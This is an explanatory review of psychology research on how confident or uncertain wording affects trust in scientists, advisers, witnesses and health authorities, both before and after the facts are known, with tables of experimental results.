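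No type of uncertainty significantly changed what people intended to do. Disagreement had a significant negative effect on attitudes, but the evidence for an effect on intentions is about equally strong. The average effect on both was −0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to just below zero for attitudes and from −0.24 to zero for intentions. Guo and colleagues suggest that caution can override trust when people decide how to act. For example, a shopper may admire scientists for being open about what they don't know about genetically modified food and still buy the conventional kind.

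Belief and trust can move in opposite directions. In Dries and colleagues' vaccine experiment, people who thought the vaccines safe trusted the "no link" statement less if they read that the finding was uncertain than if they read it without the caveat, but they were more likely to believe that there was a link. In the hurricane experiment, people who read that the reported increase was uncertain believed less in the increase, whatever they had thought before.

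The changes in belief were small, and some participants may have thought the question about belief was checking whether they had read the text. Still, the results differ from those of an experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, in which a message about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. Missing data may have moved people in the same direction because, unlike a disagreement, it doesn't give readers a side to join.

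A message must also reach people before they can trust or believe it. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) examined posts on Twitter, now X, from November 2017 to January 2023 that contained phrases such as "new paper" or "study shows". The researchers scored how uncertain each post sounded, using a language model trained on sentences that people had rated for certainty. They developed their hypothesis on a tenth of the data and tested it on the rest, 2,162,661 posts by 888,352 users.

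More uncertain posts spread less. When a user wrote a post that was one standard deviation more uncertain than their own average, it was shared about 4% less often. Users who were one standard deviation more uncertain in general got about 10% fewer shares per post. The within-user comparison is more convincing because it rules out differences between people, such as fame, as the explanation. The 4% effect is small but larger than the effect of emotional language in the same data. Stavrova and colleagues calculate that a user would need almost 43,000 more followers to increase sharing by the same amount.

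However, the posts differed in more than their certainty. A user may hedge more when a finding is minor or hard to explain, and such findings would spread less anyway. The researchers controlled for length and emotional tone but could not control for how interesting the finding was. The language model's certainty scores were also imperfect. They correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of 100 posts, even though the researchers had picked these from the most and least certain posts in the exploratory data.

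To isolate the effect of the wording, Stavrova and colleagues ran an experiment with 292 people. They took ten of the posts and had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of each. In the certain version of a post about a probiotic, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" a benefit, while in the uncertain one the probiotic "might potentially" have it. People were less willing to share the uncertain versions (d = 0.22) and trusted them less (d = 0.39).

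This experiment lacks a neutral version, so it can't show whether doubt lowered trust or emphatic certainty raised it. The original post said the probiotic "may" increase the absorption of amino acids, which is close to the uncertain wording. The loss of trust is also much larger than the average in the syntheses, as one would expect if the comparison text asserted certainty rather than just leaving out doubt.

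Even so, the gap in sharing matters because a scientist who adds a caveat may keep the trust of everyone who reads the post and still have fewer readers. People's willingness to share a post depended at least as much on how useful and interesting they thought their followers would find it as on how much they trusted it.

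## The confidence heuristic: why sure speakers are believed

Stavrova and colleagues found that people trusted posts about new research more when the posts were worded with certainty than when they were worded with uncertainty. A common explanation is the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. But people do not apply it to every caveat, since numeric ranges in news texts barely reduced trust in the people who gave them. The two findings are compatible because a speaker can sound sure while saying that an outcome is uncertain.

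### How listeners can learn from confidence

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic in a 1995 paper on game theory. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes how it links knowledge to persuasion. People who know more about a question tend to feel surer of their answer, people who feel sure tend to sound sure, and listeners tend to believe people who sound sure.

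In their example, two friends, Ava and Ben, are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found the Thai one much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends would enjoy the Thai food more, and both would rather eat together than not at all. Ava will probably sound surer, and it makes sense for Ben to defer to her even if she never mentions her sister.

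Suppose that Ava's information points to the better restaurant 90% of the time and Ben's only 55%. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they end up at the better restaurant 72.5% of the time. If Ava always sounds surer and they follow the surer person, they get there 90% of the time. Thomas and McFadyen proved more generally that when two people want the same outcome but have different information, following the confidence heuristic reliably leads them to the best joint decision.

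Their proof assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence. If Ben always sounds as sure as Ava, perhaps out of habit or vanity, Ava's tone no longer helps them choose, and they can do no better than a coin toss. The proof also assumes that the two people have the same interests. A used-car dealer may well know more about a car than the customer, but a confident promise that it will last five years tells the customer nothing, because a dealer with a bad car would make the same promise.

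Listeners seem to take an adviser's incentives into account. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, describes an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which people took much less advice from an adviser they were competing with. Their caution was justified, because competing advisers were more likely to mislead them.

People who make public claims about science often share some of their audience's interests but not others. An engineer advising a port town about flooding doesn't want residents to be flooded, but may want the contract for the sea wall. How much the engineer's confidence should count depends on which interest residents think is stronger.

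Confidence matters more when speakers can't easily explain their reasons. When a question has a provable answer, someone who knows it can often persuade others by argument, without sounding especially sure. But a resident who can't assess an engineer's model of melting ice has little to go on besides the engineer's manner and reputation.

### Pairs with unequal evidence

Most earlier researchers had tested only whether confident speakers persuade. Pulford and colleagues also tested whether knowledge makes speakers confident in the first place. They ran three experiments with pairs of students, who earned money for good joint decisions.

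In the first experiment, pairs of students imagined that they were looking at portraits of a criminal made from two witnesses' descriptions. Each student saw one portrait, and both saw the same nine photographs of suspects. One portrait closely resembled one of the photographs, while the other resembled none. Partners couldn't see each other's portraits, but they could talk for up to two minutes before each chose a suspect. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people. Over the session, each student had the better portrait as often as the worse one.

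The second experiment used an easier task, deciding which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. Again, one partner had clear evidence and the other had almost none. The third used the same shapes, but some pairs typed messages to each other from separate rooms.

| Task | Pairs | Average confidence with strong and weak evidence (0 to 100) | Both chose the option that the strong evidence favoured | Both chose another option |
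|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 28 | 70 and 57 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes, face to face | 41 | 84 and 68 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, face to face or by message | 39 | 82 and 71 | 85% | 10% |

The figures for shapes exaggerate how much persuasion took place, because with only two options, a student with no useful evidence would pick the right shape about half the time. When the researchers tested the shapes on people working alone, 53% of those with weak evidence and 90.5% of those with strong evidence chose correctly. If one person from each group were paired, both would therefore choose correctly about 48% of the time without talking, so conferring raised the figure by about 38 percentage points. By the same calculation, both members of a pair would have chosen the right face only about 5% of the time, so conferring raised that figure by about 56 points.

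Conferring also made better-informed students less accurate, as they sometimes gave way to their partners. Students with a good portrait identified the culprit 73% of the time when working alone, but only 66% of the time after talking to a partner with a poor portrait.

The experiments don't show that confidence alone persuaded people, because the researchers varied the evidence, and confidence changed with it. Students with a good portrait could also describe it, and many compared ears and hairstyles in detail. The shapes left less to discuss, and in many conversations one partner named a shape and the other agreed. In the third experiment, the partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of rounds. Students who suggested an answer first more often were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak, so their partners may have taken speed as a sign of knowledge.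 Typed messages worked as well as conversation, which suggests that tone of voice and facial expression were not essential.

Persuasiveness did not depend on knowledge alone. In the third experiment, students with dominant personalities were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak, but not when it was strong. The conditions suited the heuristic unusually well, since both partners knew they would earn money only by agreeing. Pulford and colleagues leave open whether the heuristic works the same way between people who are partly competing.

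### When confidence exceeds knowledge

Listeners who rely on confidence can be misled by an overconfident speaker. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the facts justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

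The students' other answers help explain why. The adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many stocks they thought the adviser had called correctly. Suppose two advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do. The one who said 70% each time was calibrated and the one who said 95% was overconfident, but both made seven correct calls. A listener who takes confidence as a sign of accuracy would credit the more confident adviser with more correct calls.

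These advisers were imaginary, and Pulford and colleagues point out that participants in such studies usually have no money at stake. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied people who tried to sell their advice. Advisers were overconfident both in an experiment where they competed for customers and in one where each had a single customer. Overconfidence helped them sell in both, but competition made them more overconfident. This happened even in a third study, in which some advisers were better than others.

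Moore had described an experiment of this kind at a conference in 2009. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reprints New Scientist's report of it, gives more detail. Volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs over eight rounds and could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when each buyer could only accept or refuse a single adviser's advice.

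Competition can raise advisers' stated confidence without improving their accuracy, even if no one sets out to deceive. An adviser who honestly claims to be 70% sure loses customers to a rival who claims 85%. The honest adviser can win them back by claiming 90%, which carries no penalty until the answer is known, and then the rival has a reason to go higher. Stated confidence also becomes less useful for telling advisers apart, because those who know least have the most room to exaggerate. Someone who should be 55% sure can add 40 points, while someone who should be 90% sure can add fewer than 10.

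In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Marketplace's *It's not what you say* (2009) quoted New Scientist's suggestion that the study explains why pundits who failed to predict the financial crisis were still being paid for their opinions. The comparison is loose because Moore's buyers had to choose an adviser before hearing the advice, whereas a pundit's audience can judge the opinion itself.

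### A sure manner and certain advice

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, as INSEAD Knowledge summarises it, that experts who admit their ignorance can expect to lose their place to more confident rivals, who gain clients' trust more easily. But admitting ignorance is different from giving uncertain advice. A forecaster who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" expresses doubt about their own judgment, while one who says "there is a 60% chance of rain" may be entirely sure of the 60% and uncertain only about the weather.

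Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested the speaker's manner and the content of the advice separately in 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, earning more if they were right. Each piece of advice came from a different adviser. The researchers based the advice on betting markets so that it was always good, but varied the wording. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

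The table combines results from *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) with results quoted from the paper in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2022). Most comparisons are with a flat prediction, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win".

| Wording | What it expresses | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Doubt about the speaker's own judgment | Much lower than for confident advisers |
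| "I am very confident that…" | Confidence in the speaker's own judgment | Higher than without the phrase |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Uncertainty about the game | Higher than a flat prediction |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Uncertainty about the game | Higher than a flat prediction |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | Both | Same as a flat prediction |
| A range of points instead of a single total | Uncertainty about the game | No lower than a single total |
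| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Uncertainty about the game | No lower than a flat prediction |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Uncertainty about the game | Lower than a flat prediction |

Participants were also as willing to follow uncertain advice as certain advice when they made their own predictions. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisers. When one gave a flat prediction and the other an approximate chance, more than 80% chose the one who gave the chance, whichever adviser came second.

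People who bet on sport know that anyone can lose a game, so a flat prediction of the winner may seem naive to them. They might be less tolerant of uncertainty on subjects where they expect an expert to know the answer.

Gaertig and Simmons found that advisers gain nothing by replacing a probability with a flat prediction, and they conclude that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. But their participants liked uncertain advice better when the probability was high, such as 73% or 85%, than when it was close to 50%. This preference makes sense because high probabilities are more useful for choosing a winner, but it also rewards an adviser who believes the chance is 55% and says 85%. Price and Stone's students, comparing two sets of probabilities, preferred the exaggerated ones. An adviser who states probabilities in a sure manner can therefore still be overconfident, and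 listeners may reward it.

The penalty for "probably" is hard to explain. "More likely" is just as vague and names the same winner, yet people didn't penalise it. Perhaps "the Cubs will probably win" sounds like a flat prediction that the speaker has come to doubt, while "more likely" sounds like a comparison the speaker is sure of. If so, listeners take "probably" as a sign of the speaker's manner. The result may also depend on context. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers warn that a manager who already favours a job candidate may prefer to hear that the person is "definitely" the best.

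The difference between manner and content explains these results better than the difference between words and numbers does. "More likely" did no harm even though it contains no number, while "I am not sure, but" did harm whatever advice followed it. One pair in Pulford and colleagues' faces experiment shows that a speaker can persuade without being certain. When one student asked the other how sure they were, the other said "near 75 to 80", and the first replied, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7," meaning the seventh photograph.

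### Estimates with a confidence interval

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people follow advice, rather than how highly they rate the adviser, in 12 studies with 17,615 people. In the ten sports studies, participants first predicted a number, such as the total points in an American football game. They then saw an estimate, usually from a statistical model, and in most studies chose whether to submit their own number or the model's. Accurate predictions earned them extra money.

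Some participants saw only a best prediction, for instance 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small, typically about 3 percentage points. In the largest sports study, with 3,842 people, participants preferred the model's number to their own for 33.1% of predictions when they saw an interval and 30.4% when they did not.

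In a July 2020 study, 3,622 Americans predicted how many people in the United States would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. They then saw a real forecast from one of 16 models and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the forecast. Someone who first guessed 140,000, saw a forecast of 150,000 and settled on 145,000 had moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 when the forecast had no uncertainty interval and 0.52 when it had one. The effect did not depend on whether people leaned towards Biden or Trump.

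In the last study, participants guessed how many of 100 people had given a certain answer to a survey, such as preferring politics to sport. They chose a human adviser's estimate over their own in 34.8% of cases when it came alone, 40.6% when it came with a 75% interval and 40.8% when it came with a wider 95% interval. Participants also thought the adviser's estimates were more accurate when they came with an interval, though the estimates were the same.

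The width of the interval therefore made little difference, much as it did for readers of unemployment figures. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people care more about signs that an adviser has considered the uncertainty than about how large it is. This would reverse the confidence heuristic, because people would take stating the uncertainty as a sign that the adviser knows the subject.

But people may also have followed these estimates because an interval let them check their own guess. Someone who predicted 70 points and reads that the total will probably lie between 30 and 60 learns that 70 is a poor guess. The effect was concentrated among people like this. In the survey study, those whose guess lay outside the 75% interval chose the adviser's number 45% of the time, compared with 37% for similar people who saw no interval. Those whose guess lay inside it chose the number slightly less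 often than people who saw no interval. In the COVID-19 study, people whose first guess lay inside the interval gave the forecast significantly less weight, perhaps because the interval reassured them that their number was reasonable.

The gain is therefore partly in information, and it might not improve an adviser's reputation. News readers who have no guess of their own have nothing to compare with the interval, which may help explain why van der Bles and colleagues found in their experiments that ranges didn't raise trust.

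Intervals can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one of the baseball studies, the adviser's numbers were random, and participants would have done better to trust their own. They still followed the adviser more often when the advice included an interval (35.4%) than when it didn't (31.1%).

### Why stated uncertainty costs scientists so little

The results on manner and content may explain why people react mildly to uncertainty in science news. The confidence heuristic concerns the speaker's manner, and a statistical office that reports unemployment as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" states its uncertainty in the content without sounding hesitant.

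A vague caveat, such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower", describes the figure and not the speaker, but it may sound like "I am not sure". It also doesn't help readers use the figure, whereas "The Cubs are more likely to win", though also vague, at least tells people which team to back. These two problems could explain why vague caveats sometimes lower trust in the source, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

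Listeners can also hear hesitation the speaker didn't intend. In Johnson and Slovic's survey, for example, some New Jersey residents took a range as a sign of ignorance.

Other listeners distrust speakers who sound too confident. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the situation gave good grounds for certainty. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sport.

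This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking were more inclined to prefer the overconfident adviser. But that result was tentative, and the two traits differ, because someone can enjoy thinking and still accept the obvious answer to a puzzle.

Rude (2023) suggested in a talk that experts might seem more credible when they give a single figure for something knowable and a range for something that depends on chance. This is plausible, since a doctor who gives a range for a patient's blood type would seem incompetent. But Woo ran five experiments on a related idea, that people would prefer advisers whose wording suited the type of uncertainty, and found that participants paid little attention to whether the wording fit.

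In further experiments, Woo found that when the evidence was clear but an adviser sounded unsure, people often became less confident of their own answer, even if the adviser agreed with it. This happened most consistently when they had been much more confident than an expert adviser. They seem to have taken the expert's doubt as a sign that the question was hard, which is sensible and doesn't require them to think less of the expert.

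Listeners can also learn more from an adviser's confidence when they hear several predictions. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied across predictions, even if they were less confident on average. An adviser who is 95% sure of one result and 60% sure of another appears able to tell easy questions from hard ones, which an adviser can't show with only one prediction.

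## What happens to confident and cautious speakers once the facts are known

Until the facts are known, listeners can judge speakers only by their manner, wording and apparent knowledge, which usually favours confident speakers. Afterwards, they can compare what a speaker said with what happened. Psychologists have studied how people make this comparison for witnesses, advisers and health authorities. A confident speaker who turns out to be wrong usually loses more trust than a cautious one, but only if listeners learn of the error and can connect it with the speaker's confidence.

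### Two advisers with the same record

In the earlier example, two advisers each called seven of ten stocks correctly, but the overconfident one said 95% every time and the calibrated one said 70%. They get different Brier scores, a common measure of how good someone's probabilities are. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

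- 95% every time: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.27
- 70% every time: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The adviser who said 95% did worse than that, despite being right seven times out of ten.

A listener can also check how well each stated confidence level fits the record. If the advisers had a 95% chance of being right each time, the probability of this sequence of seven correct calls and three errors would be 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, or about 0.00009. With a 70% chance, it would be 0.70⁷ × 0.30³, or about 0.0022. The record is therefore about 25 times as likely at 70% as at 95%.

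When a speaker claims 95% accuracy but may be right only 70% of the time, an error is much stronger evidence than a correct call. Each correct call favours 95% over 70% by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.70), while each error favours 70% by 6 to 1 (0.30 ÷ 0.05). The speaker needs about six correct calls to make up for one error, so listeners have good reason to react more strongly to a confident error than to a confident success.

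Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. If the first adviser had said 85%, the same ten results would favour 70% by only about 2 to 1. The listener would need about 45 results at the same success rate to reach 25 to 1, and few audiences follow that many predictions by one expert.

Psychologists who study listeners often use "calibration" more loosely, to mean being confident when right and unsure when wrong, a standard listeners can apply to a single statement. According to the calibration hypothesis, listeners who learn how well a speaker's confidence matched the facts judge the speaker by that match rather than by confidence alone.

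Even if cautious speakers lose less trust after an error, caution is not necessarily the better policy, because confident speakers may have started far enough ahead to remain more trusted. For example, if trust in a confident speaker falls from 6 to 4 and trust in a cautious one falls from 4 to 3, listeners still trust the confident speaker more.

### A witness caught in a mistake

The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues tested the hypothesis with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness made an error, saying that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a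 half earlier than the victim reported.

Readers found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony did not contain the error, but less credible when it did. Readers were also as likely to reach a guilty verdict with an unsure witness who made the error as with a certain witness who made none, though with about 12 readers per version the study could easily have missed a difference.

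In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had made an error about their own activities earlier that day, and then they found the unsure one more credible. The error had nothing to do with the accident, so participants were using a claim they could check to decide whom to believe about the accident itself, which they couldn't check.

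Tenney's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, explains why confidence works at first by a "presumption of calibration", meaning that listeners assume speakers know how much they know until evidence suggests otherwise. Before any feedback, this predicts the same behaviour as the confidence heuristic, but people who presume calibration should drop the assumption once they can check it. Tenney's interview experiments also suggest that observers valued self-knowledge, not just modesty.

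Judging speakers by whether their confidence matches their accuracy seems to take some maturity. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six both used speakers' confidence and accuracy to judge their credibility, but only the adults considered whether the two matched.

### When checking is free, costly or impossible

Participants in the witness studies read about the errors whether or not they wanted to. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could see an adviser's record. In the first of two studies, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw an estimate from a fictional adviser and could revise their guess. Accurate answers earned them a better chance of winning $100.

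Each participant had one of four advisers. The advisers were either highly confident in their estimates (95% on average) or not (30%), and they were either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

| Adviser's record | Credibility of confident adviser | Credibility of cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
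| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

People thought better of the cautious adviser than the confident one only when the advice was wrong. Accuracy mattered far more than confidence, and a cautious adviser who was always wrong was still much less credible than either of the accurate ones. The researchers also measured how far people moved their guesses towards the advice. Accurate advisers had more influence (a weight of 0.84, against 0.54 for inaccurate ones), and confidence made no significant difference.

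The cautious adviser who was always right was badly calibrated by the strict definition. Someone with a 30% chance of being right each time would be right five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. Yet participants rated this adviser only slightly below the confident one, and in the second study the difference was not significant. They may have credited the adviser with modesty, or preferred a pleasant surprise to an unpleasant one.

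In the second study, 377 people did the same task with five photographs. Some learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and others could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect guess earned only two tickets. The table shows how far people moved their guesses towards the advice, where 1 means adopting it completely.

| Access to the adviser's record | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
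|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the record was hidden, participants also rated the confident adviser as more credible (3.54 against 3.20). They rated the same adviser much higher, at 4.41, when they could see that the advice was right. Their stated trust without the record was therefore tentative, yet they moved their guesses just as far towards the adviser in both cases. Perhaps they had doubts but no better information.

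When information about the record had a price, 44% of participants bought it at least once. Confidence discouraged participants from checking their advisers, even though the confident advisers needed checking more. Among participants with a cautious adviser, 53% bought information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Participants who never bought any followed the confident adviser about twice as much as the cautious one (0.83 against 0.42), while buyers followed both equally. Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways.

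Not buying the information could be sensible, because it cost half of the most that anyone could earn on a photograph and arrived after the final guess, so it could help only with later photographs. Checking an expert's old predictions also takes effort and helps only later, if at all. Sah and colleagues point out that the predictions of politicians and management consultants are often too vague, conditional or distant to check.

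The difficulty of checking an adviser's confidence may also explain why students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred the overconfident financial adviser, even though they saw how the stocks performed. Both advisers predicted the same direction for each stock, but the overconfident one stated probabilities about 15 percentage points higher. Sah and colleagues suggest that students didn't notice such a small gap, especially with no money at stake. The calculation with 85% in place of 95% supports this, because ten results would barely distinguish the two advisers.

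### Confidence as a promise

Listeners may penalise a confident error because they treat confidence as a promise that the message is reliable. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that a speaker who sounds sure accepts a penalty if the message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe the speaker.

In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person. They were more likely to follow the confident person, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident person more than the confident one.

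Vullioud and colleagues also compared confidence with competence as reasons for trust. Some participants chose between two advisers who differed in confidence, others between two who differed in competence, and they followed the more confident or competent one. When the advice failed, trust in the confident adviser fell further than trust in the competent one. This fits the idea that listeners treat confidence as a promise and react when it is broken, but they could also react this way without feeling let down. After a mistake, they still have other evidence that the competent adviser is competent, but no other reason to trust an adviser they followed only for sounding sure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure both blame and how accurate people expect the adviser to be next time.

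### Confidence without words

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, describe research by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore in which people who had acted confident through tone and posture kept their status in a group even after others saw how poorly they had performed. In another study, however, overconfident job applicants lost out once it emerged that they had exaggerated a crucial skill. Tenney and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on whether people stated their confidence in words.

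In the first experiment, 444 Americans chose a partner for a paid task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Both candidates had done a practice round. Half the participants read a statement from each candidate. One said he was confident he had done better than the vast majority, and the other said he had probably scored below average. The rest watched 30-second videos in which the candidates talked only about their background. One stretched out and spoke firmly, and the other hunched, looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both had scored below average.

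| Form of confidence or caution | Confident candidate, before and after the score | Cautious candidate, before and after the score | Share choosing the confident candidate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 4.39, 2.80 | 3.19, 3.19 | 68%, 40% |
| Manner on video | 4.12, 2.82 | 3.07, 2.45 | 69%, 67% |

Participants rated, on a 6-point scale, how much they wanted each candidate as a partner. Most people switched to the cautious candidate after a written statement but kept preferring the confident one after a video.

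The rating of the man with the confident manner fell almost as far as that of the man who had boasted in writing, and the two ended up level. The main difference was between the cautious candidates. The one who had written that he probably scored below average lost nothing, because he was right, while the one who had only looked timid lost 0.62 points, because he had made no claim that his low score could confirm. A repeat of the experiment with women as candidates produced the same pattern.

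An experiment with 256 students gives better evidence that overconfident people lose less standing when they show confidence through their manner. The students either read the same written statements or met the candidates in person, and the candidates' scores were average rather than poor. The confident candidate's rating fell by 0.89 points after a written boast but by only 0.41 after a confident conversation.

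Tenney and colleagues attribute these findings to plausible deniability. A loud voice doesn't show whether someone is 60% or 95% sure, or of what. In a further experiment with 462 people, both candidates claimed after the results that they had never been confident of their ability. Participants found this much more believable from the candidate who had only acted confident (3.63 out of 6) than from the one who had put his confidence in writing (2.33).

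A fourth experiment varied whether participants could connect a man's confident manner to the emotion task. Everyone watched the same silent behaviour, in which one man nodded and tapped briskly on a tablet and the other hesitated over it. Some participants believed the men were doing the emotion task, and others believed they were rating products. After the poor scores came out, 63% still preferred the confident man if they thought he had been rating products, but only 47% did if they thought he had been doing the task. People therefore penalise a confident manner once they can tie it to something that turned out to be false.

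A scientist who writes "we are 95% sure" leaves a record that anyone can check. But one who makes a vaguer claim in a commanding voice on television may keep the benefit of sounding sure without much risk. Putting caution in writing also has an advantage over sounding hesitant, because people can later see that the caution was right.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A speaker can also be right by luck. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, asked whether listeners care about the quality of the evidence behind a confident claim as well as its truth. They built on *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), which found that a confident witness could regain credibility after an error if the error was justified.

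Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident who disagreed about which driver was at fault. Both identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. One witness was confident about everything, and the other about everything except the identification. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which one to believe. They did both again after each of two new pieces of information.

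| What participants had learned | Credibility of confident witness | Credibility of cautious witness | Share believing the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (108 people)** | | | |
| Only the statements | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The real passenger had an identical twin, also a friend of the driver | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
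| **Second experiment (109 people)** | | | |
| Only the statements | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Camera footage showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

Because the twin gave the confident witness a good excuse, the witness regained most of the lost credibility. In the second experiment, the confident witness was right but still lost 1.36 points when the evidence proved to be weak. By the end, participants found the cautious witness more credible but were evenly divided over which one to believe, so caution had no clear advantage even here.

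Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that having good evidence matters more than being right. The final ratings support this, and they can be compared across the two experiments because participants were assigned at random. The confident witness who was wrong for good reasons scored 4.07, while the one who was right for bad reasons scored 3.43. However, participants always learned about the evidence last, which may have given it extra influence. The camera footage was also damning, since a witness who confidently identifies a face he couldn't have seen may be lying. Listeners might react less strongly to a scientist who overstates what a small study can prove, which is a milder fault.

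Listeners can check a claim against its evidence without waiting for the outcome. A resident who learns that the port engineer's firm forecast of 40 cm is based on 30 years of tide records can judge that confidence today. Pozzi and Mazzarella did not test this directly, because their participants learned the outcome before the evidence. But in the second experiment, weak evidence still counted against the confident witness even though the outcome was in that witness's favour.

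The cautious witness's rating barely changed in either experiment, because a cautious speaker commits to little. It was 4.10 after both wrong and right identifications. Pozzi and Mazzarella also describe research by Kominsky and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to believe a confident speaker about things that someone could know, and a cautious or openly ignorant one about things that no one could know.

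### Health advice that later proves wrong

In two experiments on vaccines, which come closer to science communication, a single authority makes a claim and later evidence contradicts it. In *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024), 800 people read a statement from a fictitious public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. Undark's interview with Dries, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), describes the four versions of the statement. One expressed no uncertainty, and another called the finding uncertain without giving a reason. The other two gave a reason for the uncertainty, either the small number of people vaccinated so far or the messiness of tracking what happened to patients.

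Participants then read new evidence that the statement was wrong. Those who had read a caveat lost less trust in the authority than those who had not, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust. Explanations also made little difference in Schneider and colleagues' study of evidence labels, which suggests that admitting uncertainty matters more than explaining it.

Gretton and Mastroianni describe a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues (2022). British participants read either a certain or an uncertain announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine works, then learned that the vaccine was less effective than the announcement had indicated. Trust in the government representative fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had read the certain version (d = 0.34). That group's willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, with the same effect size.

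According to Gretton and Mastroianni, caveats did not affect initial trust in these experiments. People who had read a caveat therefore started out about as trusting as the others and ended up more trusting, so their smaller loss was not just a result of having less trust to lose. This shows only that cautious authorities lose less trust. Each participant saw one authority, so the results don't show whom people would choose if a cautious agency and a confident one gave rival advice. Before the facts come out, the confident agency might attract more followers.

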